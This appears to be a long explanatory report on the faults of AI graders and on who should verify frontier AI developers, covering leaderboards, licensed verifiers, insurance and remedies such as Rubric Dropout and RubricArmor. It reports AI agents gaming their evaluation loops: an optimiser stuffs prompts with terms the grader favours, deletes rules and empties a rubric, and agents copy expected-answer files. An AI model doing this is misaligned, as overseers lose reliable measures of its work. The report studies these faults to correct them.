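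A stable ranking doesn't rule out a shared blind spot, because all three graders could miss the same fault. The human verdicts are a better check. Parents and clinicians judged 1,021 responses to 205 of the prompts. The panel of graders agreed with parents about as well as parents agreed with one another (0.55 against 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), although the figure for agreement among parents comes from only 30 prompts.

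A program that answers every CAREBench prompt with "Sorry, I cannot help with that request" also passes 99.9 percent of the time, a problem that changing the grader would not fix. The researchers intend the test to be used alongside others that penalise needless refusals. They have published the test's 500 prompts but kept a larger pool private so that they can later check whether developers have trained for the published ones.

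### Testing many versions and publishing one

Even a fair grader can't stop a developer from choosing which version of its model gets a public score. On the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that a few companies had privately tested many versions there and published only the scores they liked. Meta had tested 27 versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

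If a developer tests 27 equally good versions, and chance gives each score an error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average. Picking that score resembles rating shopping, except that the developer shows many products to one rater instead of one product to many. An arranger who ran trial pools through a rating agency's software did much the same.

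If voters keep scoring the chosen version after its release, the lucky part of its score will fade. A version may also have won because voters like its style, and new votes won't remove that advantage. Repeated testing helps a developer learn what voters like. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the leaderboard's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 percent. In their experiments, training on leaderboard data improved results on Arena-style questions by up to 112 percent in relative terms.

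LMArena disputed the study, replying that all developers were welcome to submit more models and that a company which chose to test fewer was not being treated unfairly. Earlier that month it had criticised Meta for not making clear that the Llama 4 version on the leaderboard was customised to appeal to voters, and said it was updating its policies. Equal access would make the contest fairer between developers but would not make the published scores more accurate, since every developer could then publish the version that happened to score highest.

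### Loops that rewrite their own instructions

Selection of this kind can also run without people. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running automated loops for contract analysis, legal compliance and code assessment. Each loop has four steps:

1. An AI agent does a set of tasks by following a written prompt.
2. An AI grader, or a program that relies on one, scores the results.
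3. Another AI model, the optimiser, studies the failures and rewrites the prompt.
4. The loop tries the new prompt and keeps it if the score has not fallen.

Only the agent's instructions change, not its training. The agent, the grader and the optimiser were all models from one developer's family.

In one compliance task, the grader compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers and gave extra weight to certain terms. Although nobody had pointed the optimiser to these terms, it rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed passage full of them. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the agent became no better at finding faulty clauses.

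The size of the jump is less certain than its direction. The two rates seem to come from different sets of cases, because a single set would need at least 65 cases to produce both percentages, and the compliance tasks had fewer than 20 each. Wahi also ran each test only once.

Other failures came from the machinery around the grader:

- A faulty import had labelled some contracts that broke tax rules as compliant. When the agent correctly objected to one, the grader marked it wrong, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the prompt.
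- An optimiser replaced a code grader's whole rubric with a placeholder. The grader's output became unreadable, so the software recorded a default 3 out of 5 for everything. Because 3 was closer to the reference scores than the grader's real verdicts had been, the loop chose the empty rubric as the best version.
- Some agents found files containing the expected answers and copied them. They scored 100 percent on 47 contract cases, but the same agent scored 68.1 percent without access to the files.

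The tax example resembles S&P's problem with its loan data, because the error was in records that everyone downstream trusted. The copied answers, however, earned a perfect score without exploiting any weakness in the grader's judgement, so a better grader would have accepted them too.

The graders also misjudged quality. One gave a program 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional style, though it would run out of memory under sustained load. A human expert gave it 1. Wahi's team tuned a code grader on 15 sets of files until its scores exactly matched the reference scores 80 percent of the time, but on all 54 sets they matched 51.9 percent of the time. Part of the drop may be due to the reference scores, since people scored the first 15 sets and an AI model scored the other 39.

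Wahi's team happened to notice these failures, so they don't show how common each kind is. Over about 50 rounds, the team's automatic checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. For six of those changes, an AI reviewer had approved a new prompt that then lowered the pass rate, once from 88.9 to 33.3 percent. On the largest task, which had 100 cases, the checks never had to reject or reverse a change.

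### Licensed verifiers and the bills behind them

A company can inspect its own loop, but outsiders who depend on a developer's safety claims usually can't inspect the developer. One proposed answer is the independent verification organisation, a private body that checks AI developers under a government licence. In the usual version, the government decides what outcome counts as safe enough, and licensed verifiers compete to check whether developers achieve it. Four American measures had taken up the idea by autumn 2026:

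| Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, US House | Requires the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier | In committee since July 23, 2026 |
| SB 813, California | Would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met an accredited private body's standards | Failed in the 2026 session |
| Pilot programme, Connecticut | Lets the state approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates help a company in court | Law since spring 2026 |
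| Study, Virginia | Tells a state commission to examine the idea | Ordered |

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the state measures. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on the federal bill after the day it was introduced and referred to two House committees. In mid-September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the AI bills approved by committees had reached the House floor.

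The *FRONTIER Act*, a 2026 U.S. House bill, would require two kinds of check. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework is adequate. Rating agencies before 2008 would have needed both checks, since S&P departed from its CDO model and the model was also wrong.

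The verifier would report at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hold back a bad report. The yearly audit has less protection against this, because the auditor sends its report to the developer, which then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

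A verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval to get a licence. It loses the licence if models it verified turn out not to be safe enough, unless it had found the weakness and recommended adequate fixes that the developer failed to make. Excessive caution is not a listed ground for losing a licence. Like rating agencies after Dodd-Frank, verifiers might protect themselves by finding fault with everything, since a long list of recommendations would be their best defence against losing the licence.

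Supporters value competition because technical rules written into law soon go out of date. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed verifiers, praises the bill for letting verifiers improve their methods while the government can remove those whose work fails in practice. But the bill targets rare harms, defining catastrophic risk by events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Suppose each of a careful verifier's clients has a 1 percent yearly chance of such an event, and each of a lax verifier's clients has a 3 percent chance. With five clients each over five years, the careful verifier has a 78 percent chance of a clean record and the lax one has a 47 percent chance. The government would therefore have to judge the verifiers' work directly instead of waiting for disasters.

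### Who hires the referee

AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers under these plans, which gives the verifiers a reason to be lenient. The FRONTIER Act's ban on result-based fees for its yearly audit removes only part of that reason, because a developer unhappy with a verdict can still hire a different auditor next time, much as issuers could switch agencies after a harsh rating.

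The small number of clients makes this worse. If the 10 percent rule for American rating agencies applied to verifiers, one that earned all its revenue from the largest developers would need at least 11 of them as clients, all paying about the same. Few companies are likely to exceed the bill's $10 billion threshold, and several verifiers would have to share them.

Reputation may not be enough to keep verifiers strict. In *AI Gatekeepers*, Langenbucher (2026) explains the standard theory that an auditor with many clients won't risk its reputation to please one of them. The theory fails when the market can't see the auditor's mistakes, when one client provides too much of the auditor's income, or when a boom makes investors careless. At least the first two conditions seem likely for verifiers of frontier AI.

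Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that being purely independent is "nearly impossible" so far. Chowdhury also reports always working with the client to define a good result, because the field has no clear standards. This is sensible when every product is different, but it lets the client help write the criteria it is graded on, which is one half of co-adaptation.

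The same article lists AI graders among evaluators' normal tools. An evaluator can be financially independent of a developer and still grade with that developer's model, or with a rival's model that makes the same mistakes. A licensing review limited to ownership and fees would not detect this.

Support for outside checks has nevertheless spread to the companies that would be checked. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the plan for third-party reviews. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* calls OpenAI's own proposal the weakest of three, because developers would hire their own auditors without government licensing. Fathom backs licensing, so it has an interest in this comparison. It leaves open whether several verifiers should compete. Bolton and colleagues' model gives a reason to doubt that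 they should, since a second honest rater can do harm when the rated party chooses which verdict to show.

Philanthropy can replace some of the developers' money. Fortune (2026) reported in January that AVERI, an institute that OpenAI's former policy chief Miles Brundage founded to promote audits, had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted to cover 14 staff for two years. Its funders include Fathom and an AI insurer, which are not developers but could gain if audits became compulsory.

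### Making insurers bear the loss

AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a danger, whereas a rating agency collected its fee whether or not the security failed. Insurers may also invest in safety that no single client would pay for. The Institute for Law and AI gives the example of fire insurance, where making one house fire-resistant also protects its neighbours. A company that insures most of the street benefits from the neighbours' safety, while the owner of the house gains nothing from it.

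Developers could still shop among insurers, and the lowest of several honest quotes will tend to be too low, just as the highest of several honest ratings tends to be too high. An insurer has good reason to add a margin for this because it pays for the mistake. But its loss is limited by the policy limit and its own capital, so it has little reason to study disasters much larger than that.

Insurers also lack information they need. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that they can't see which models their clients run or whether the promised safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a way to verify their clients' defences. A 2026 Fortune article supporting the FRONTIER Act therefore treats verification as something insurance needs, not as an alternative to it.

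Having money at stake also doesn't prevent shared mistakes, as Morgan Stanley's losses on AAA slices of CDOs showed. If insurers judge developers with the same tests and AI graders that the developers use, they could make equally honest mistakes.

### Public examiners and levels of assurance

Governments could also do the examining themselves. An advocacy group's plan (ARI, 2026) would have federal examiners test models and inspect every covered developer from the start. Private verifiers might assist later, but only the government could impose binding consequences. Developers could no longer choose who examines them, but the government would have to hire enough experts.

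*Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares nine inspection systems in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Public bodies tended to do more of the inspection where the risks were severe and the information was sensitive. The researchers therefore recommend that public bodies take part in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms could handle security and governance audits under public supervision. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff. The study describes how industries divide inspection between public and private bodies but doesn't measure which division works best.

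Whoever does the checking, its depth matters as much as its independence. An AAA rating based on unchecked loan data looked the same as any other. Brundage and dozens of co-authors propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that every audit should carry one of four assurance levels, which tell readers how much the auditor had to take on trust:

| Level | What it involves | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A time-limited audit of particular systems, relying heavily on what the company provides | Yes, the best current practice |
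| 2 | More access to private information, less reliance on the company's word, and a look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions and wider coverage than level 2 | No |
| 4 | Continuous checking that can rule out serious deception by the company | No |

The proposal also calls for standard contract terms that stop companies from picking favourable auditors, waiting periods for staff who move between developers and auditors, and research into other ways of paying for audits. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of checking the company's preferred ones, and a finding would lapse when the assumptions behind it no longer held. Several co-authors work for organisations that audit, evaluate or insure AI, so they could benefit from the demand the proposal would create.

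The proposal mentions letting an AI model summarise or analyse information that is too secret to share with auditors. This could bring back the original problem, because the auditors would depend on that model to pick out what matters. If the model came from the developer, or made the same mistakes as the model under audit, its output could omit a fault that no person had seen.

Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, criticizes the FRONTIER Act, arguing that oversight begins too late unless developers keep records as events happen. Such records would at least give auditors something to compare with a summary, but even an independent auditor with full access would still need a reliable test of safety. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors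 intend.

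## Trials of remedies for AI graders

Researchers have tested ways to correct AI graders, the criteria they apply and the training that uses their scores. Self-preference, adaptation to fixed criteria and shared blind spots are separate faults, so a remedy for one may not fix the others.

### Disguising who wrote an answer

If graders favour their own answers because they recognise them, making those answers harder to recognise should reduce the bias. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) tested this with multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles. Each model picked an option and gave a short reason. A grader then compared its own answer with another model's, in both orders. The study kept only pairs in which exactly one answer was right and the verdict didn't depend on the order. Graders favoured their own wrong answers more when they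 recognised them, with a correlation of 0.63.

For the disguise, a model outside the test replaced two words in the grader's own answer with synonyms. The table shows how often four graders chose the rival's right answer over their own wrong one:

| Grader | Original wording | Two words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% |
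| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% |

Human annotators who compared 500 altered answers with the originals found no difference in quality, so the synonyms don't seem to have worked by making the answers worse. But the gain is small, and three of the four graders still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time.

Disguising a strong grader's own answers can also make it less accurate, because its answer is usually the better one. DeepSeek-V3's answer was better in 66 percent of its comparisons. If disguise lowers its support for its own answers by 6 points, whether or not they are better, its accuracy rises by 6 points on 34 percent of comparisons and falls by 6 points on the rest, a net loss of about 2 points. DeepSeek-V3's actual overall accuracy fell by 2.8 points, although six of the nine graders tested became more accurate.

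Mahbub and Feng then tried a fuller disguise, in which the grader rewrote the rival's answer so that both answers were in the grader's style. Favouritism rose, although they had expected it to fall further. With no difference in style left, graders chose the answer whose conclusion they agreed with, which Mahbub and Feng call "shared belief". Rewording cannot remove this preference without changing what the answer claims. This is less favouritism than a shared blind spot, since the grader would accept the same mistake from any model.

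Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, changed the grader's task instead of the answers. They paired answers that two strong graders had scored within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale, so that a fair grader would have little reason to prefer its own. Asking for a comparison on each dimension of quality, instead of one overall verdict, cut self-preference by 31.5 percent on average. The remaining bias fits Pombal and colleagues' finding that graders still favour themselves when they mark one criterion at a time.

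### Mixing graders from different families

A panel dilutes each grader's favouritism towards related models. Awuni and colleagues found that graders add an average of 6.7 points to a related model's share of the vote. If one of four equally weighted graders did this, the panel's verdict would shift by only 1.7 points. If every candidate is related to one grader on the panel, these advantages roughly cancel.

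Awuni and colleagues compared such a balanced panel with panels in which one grader shared a family with one of the two candidates. The outcome changed in 18.5 percent of comparisons. Favouritism doesn't explain all of these changes, because any change of members alters some verdicts. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2 and 13.4 percent of outcomes. *CoEval* (2026) likewise reports that the mix of families on a panel matters more than the number of graders.

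A panel can also leave out each model's vote on its own answers. In the medical rankings by Ansari and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol came first 8.3 percent of the time and Gemini 3.7 Flash only 1.3 percent, even though Gemini had the better average rank. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the eight graders and had the largest self-preference, so its own votes may account for much of its lead in first places.

Mixing model families does much less to reduce shared mistakes, which make a panel equivalent to a smaller number of independent graders. All nine of Kohli's graders were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. On two of three language tests, the best single grader beat the majority vote of all nine, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Giving more weight to the more reliable graders closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the real panel and an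 independent one, even when the method had access to the right answers.

Training a grader on human preferences may help more than adding graders. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of how people react to advertising in AI answers, one small grader trained on human preferences matched them better than a majority vote of eight graders did.

### Pulling graders towards their consensus

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, correct each grader separately and use the panel's average as the target. Their method builds on Elo ratings, which come from chess. After each comparison, a model's rating changes as follows:

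new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

K, which is normally fixed, sets how far one result can move the rating. In UDA, a small neural network chooses K for each comparison and can soften the result, for example by counting a win as 0.7 instead of 1. It bases both choices partly on how closely each answer resembles the grader's own answer to the same question. The network learns without human labels, by bringing each grader's ratings closer to the average of all ten graders.

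On 100 new prompts, correcting the graders raised the average correlation between a grader's ratings and human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81. Averaging the ratings of the ten uncorrected graders gave a higher correlation, 0.89, so a developer who already has ten sets of ratings should simply average them. All of these correlations are based on only ten graded models.

A further test shows that agreement among graders is a risky goal. Withholding the information about the grader's own answer made the graders agree with one another even more closely, but it lowered their correlation with human rankings to 0.51, below its starting level.

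The consensus can't remove an error that most graders share. Suppose an answer deserves 6 out of 10 and five graders score it. In one case their errors are unrelated, and in the other, four of them add 3 points because the answer is long:

| Errors | Scores | Average | Total error before | Total error if all move to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 9, 3, 7, 5, 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Mostly shared | 9, 9, 9, 9, 6 | 8.4 | 12 | 12 |

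When graders mostly share the same errors, moving their scores to the average spreads the same total error evenly among them. The four graders that overrate length improve slightly, and the accurate one gets much worse. If all five graders correctly give a shorter answer 8, the correction raises the accurate grader's score for the longer answer from below 8 to above 8, so it then ranks the two answers wrongly. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method might reinforce a bias that most graders share.

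### Hiding part of the rubric at each training step

Other remedies target the reward hacking that fixed criteria allow. *Rubric Dropout* ignores a random share of the criteria, usually 30 to 50 percent, each time it calculates the reward. It scores all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion then raises the reward only on training steps that use that criterion, while an answer that is better in many ways still scores well.

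The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, grade answers to separate test questions every 20 steps. These are the results for the model with 8 billion parameters:

| | Science, full rubric | Science, half hidden | Medicine, full rubric | Medicine, half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best reference score | 67.5 | 69.8 | 31.2 | 31.5 |
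| Average reference score, steps 400–600 | 50.4 | 57.4 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Criteria that only the training grader credits | 37.3% | 29.5% | 40.4% | 37.2% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The best version trained on the full science rubric would have scored 67.5, ten points above the late average with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful to developers who can't afford a reference grader to determine when to stop training. Hiding 60 percent of the medical criteria produced slightly worse results than hiding none.

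The medical result is also uncertain because the researchers ran nearly every setting only once. In the one setting they repeated, two runs with the same dropout rate differed by 3.1 points, more than the gain in medicine at 8 billion parameters. The 7-point gain in science is more convincing.

Rubrics often have several criteria that cover the same thing. If three such criteria each have an independent 50 percent chance of being hidden, all three are hidden together only one time in eight. Block dropout, which groups similar criteria and drops each group as a unit, hides all three half the time. It raised late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, though most of these comparisons also rest on single runs.

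### Rewriting the rubric as the model learns

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) replaces the fixed rubric with one written for each set of answers:

1. The model in training writes several answers to a question.
2. A second model, the rubric writer, reads the answers and produces yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 5.
3. A third model, which never changes, applies the criteria to every answer.
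4. The scores train the graded model, and the rubric writer also trains between rounds so that it keeps up.

The rubric writer receives a reward for criteria that distinguish between the answers. The reward for each criterion is v(1 − v), where v is the share of answers that meet it. The reward is highest, at 0.25, when half the answers meet the criterion, and zero when all or none do.

This reward doesn't depend on which answers are better, since reversing every criterion would earn just as much. The researchers therefore also apply each new rubric to a separate list of answers already ranked by quality and reward the writer for reproducing that ranking, so any mistake in the ranking passes into the criteria.

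The method is weakest on mistakes that the graded model always makes. If every answer to the ibuprofen question recommends bismuth subsalicylate, a criterion that penalizes that advice does not distinguish between the answers, so it gets no credit.

Training with DynamicRubric raised Qwen3-8B's win rate on Arena-Hard from 9.0 to 21.0 percent, compared with 15.7 percent for fixed rubrics written by a far larger model. The trained models also improved on maths, science and coding questions with checkable answers, so they had learned more than how to get high scores from a grader. But the researchers tested only two rounds of joint training and did not measure how much undeserved credit the model received.

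Related methods differ in how closely they tie the grader to the graded model. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains the rubric writer and the graded model from a single base model, which seems likely to give them the same blind spots. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) keeps the grader fixed and trains the rubric writer on cases where the current scores don't separate good answers from bad ones.

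### Repairing the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricArmor, a method that looks for loopholes in a rubric before training begins. An attacking model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion. For a question about the capital of France, it might name Paris but place it in Asia. Another copy of the same model, which doesn't see the criteria, checks that the fault is real and serious. A third copy then revises the rubric, and the revision stands only if the bad answer no longer gets full marks and a reviewer approves. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

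On nine sets of paired answers, the repaired rubrics favoured the better answer 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent before repair and 74.0 percent for the best rival method. Accuracy was only 71.7 percent when the attacker described possible faults instead of writing an actual bad answer. Models trained on the repaired rubrics outperformed those trained on other rubrics in 13 of 15 comparisons, including every comparison that adjusted for length or style.

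The study did not measure reward hacking, so those adjusted comparisons are only indirect evidence that it decreased. The attacker, the checker and the reviewer are also copies of the same model, so a fault that this model doesn't detect will remain after every round.

RubricArmor is the only one of these methods designed to improve a rubric and then keep the improved version. Rubric Dropout hides criteria for one step at a time without changing them, so a rubric that omits a danger still omits it when half the criteria are hidden. DynamicRubric changes the criteria, but whether it improves them depends on its ranked examples.

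The methods may be hard to combine. Repaired rubrics for one benchmark averaged fewer than five criteria, and Rubric Dropout always keeps at least three, so it would have few criteria to hide.

### Running tests and checking proofs

None of these remedies helps much against shared blind spots, which call for a check that doesn't depend on a model's opinion. The simplest such check for code is to run it. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) runs database queries to evaluate panels that accept a query only when every grader approves. Running a query can expose a fault that every grader missed and that a unanimous panel would therefore accept.

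Mahbub and Feng asked a model to restyle programs without changing what the programs did, then ran the original and restyled versions on the same tests. The outputs differed in about 2 percent of cases, and the researchers could discard those programs without anyone having to judge the code.

Tests catch bugs only in the cases they cover. If a bug affects 2 percent of possible inputs, 20 random tests have a 67 percent chance of missing it, and 100 tests have a 13 percent chance. If a model misreads a task and also writes the tests, the tests may contain the same mistake. Agents can also find the expected answers and copy them, as they did in Wahi's loops.

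A formal proof about a program covers every possible input. Software called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from fixed rules, so a language model's factual errors can't affect the check. But someone has to state precisely what the code should do, and the checker can't test whether that statement matches what people wanted. If the statement requires only that a sorting program's output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Nobody can write such a statement for most of the questions that developers grade with rubrics, such as requests for medical advice.

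### Paying human experts

People can judge open-ended answers, but they cost far more than AI graders. Yang, Hu and colleagues scored 2,000 answers with two AI graders for $77.81, or about 4 cents an answer. They estimate that human scoring would have cost $5,000 to $7,500, or about $2.50 to $3.75 an answer. Each training run in the RubricArmor study went through 2,000 questions three times, with eight answers scored per question each time. At those prices, human scoring of the 48,000 answers in a single run would cost $120,000 to $180,000.

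Spot checks are affordable, at roughly $750 to $1,125 for a person to read 300 random answers. If the AI graders miss a serious fault in 1 percent of answers, a sample of that size has a 95 percent chance of including at least one such answer, though the reader still has to recognise the fault.

Experts often disagree. Awuni and colleagues excluded one of their three graduate-trained annotators, whose verdicts barely matched the others'. The remaining two still disagreed on a third of the comparisons. In the study by Yang, Hu and colleagues, three experts sorted answers into groups of equal quality, and their agreement was 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

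But people's mistakes overlap less than AI models' do. On Kohli's three language tests, the human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the AI graders. The right answer in those tests was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so the comparison can't reveal mistakes that most people share.

AI graders can only partly replace human labels. In a proof cited by Kohli, Dorner and co-authors showed that when a grader is no more capable than the model it grades, no method of correcting the grader's bias can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half.

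### Watching what happens in use

Results in use are the final test of quality, but they arrive late, like the default records that rating agencies have to publish. DynamicRubric reports one such test in the search service of WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. On live traffic, a model trained with the paper's method produced statistically significant increases over the previous model in the number of searches, time spent and positive reactions from users. The company withheld the figures and now uses the new model for all requests, tens of millions a day.

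These measures don't show that the answers were more accurate. A convincing wrong answer can earn a positive reaction, and a user who gets a poor answer may search again and stay longer. To catch a shared blind spot, a developer would have to record the harm, such as a wrong dose that someone took, and trace it to the answer.

### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Fault addressed | Strength of evidence | Remaining gap |
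|---|---|---|---|
| Disguising authorship | Self-preference | Moderate: nine graders, questions with known answers | Graders still prefer conclusions they agree with |
| Comparing separate dimensions | Self-preference | Moderate: average over many models, roughly equal pairs | More than two-thirds of the bias |
| Mixed panels | Self-preference and family preference | Moderate: the effect of membership is clear | Mistakes shared across families |
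| Consensus correction | Errors peculiar to one grader | Limited: ten models and 100 test prompts | Errors that most graders share |
| Rubric Dropout | Adaptation to fixed criteria | Limited: mostly single runs | Scores still decline, and missing criteria stay missing |
| DynamicRubric | Adaptation to fixed criteria | Limited: two rounds, no measure of undeserved credit | Faults common to all the answers |
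| RubricArmor | Loopholes in the criteria | Moderate for rubric quality, indirect for reward hacking | Faults that its own model can't recognise |
| Executed tests and formal proof | Shared blind spots | Strong where a task allows them | Untested inputs, wrong specifications and most open-ended tasks |
| Human experts | Shared blind spots | Moderate: their errors overlap less | Cost, disagreement and mistakes that most people share |
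| Real-world outcomes | Any fault with visible effects | Weak: one trial with unpublished figures | Delay, and measures that reward appeal over accuracy |
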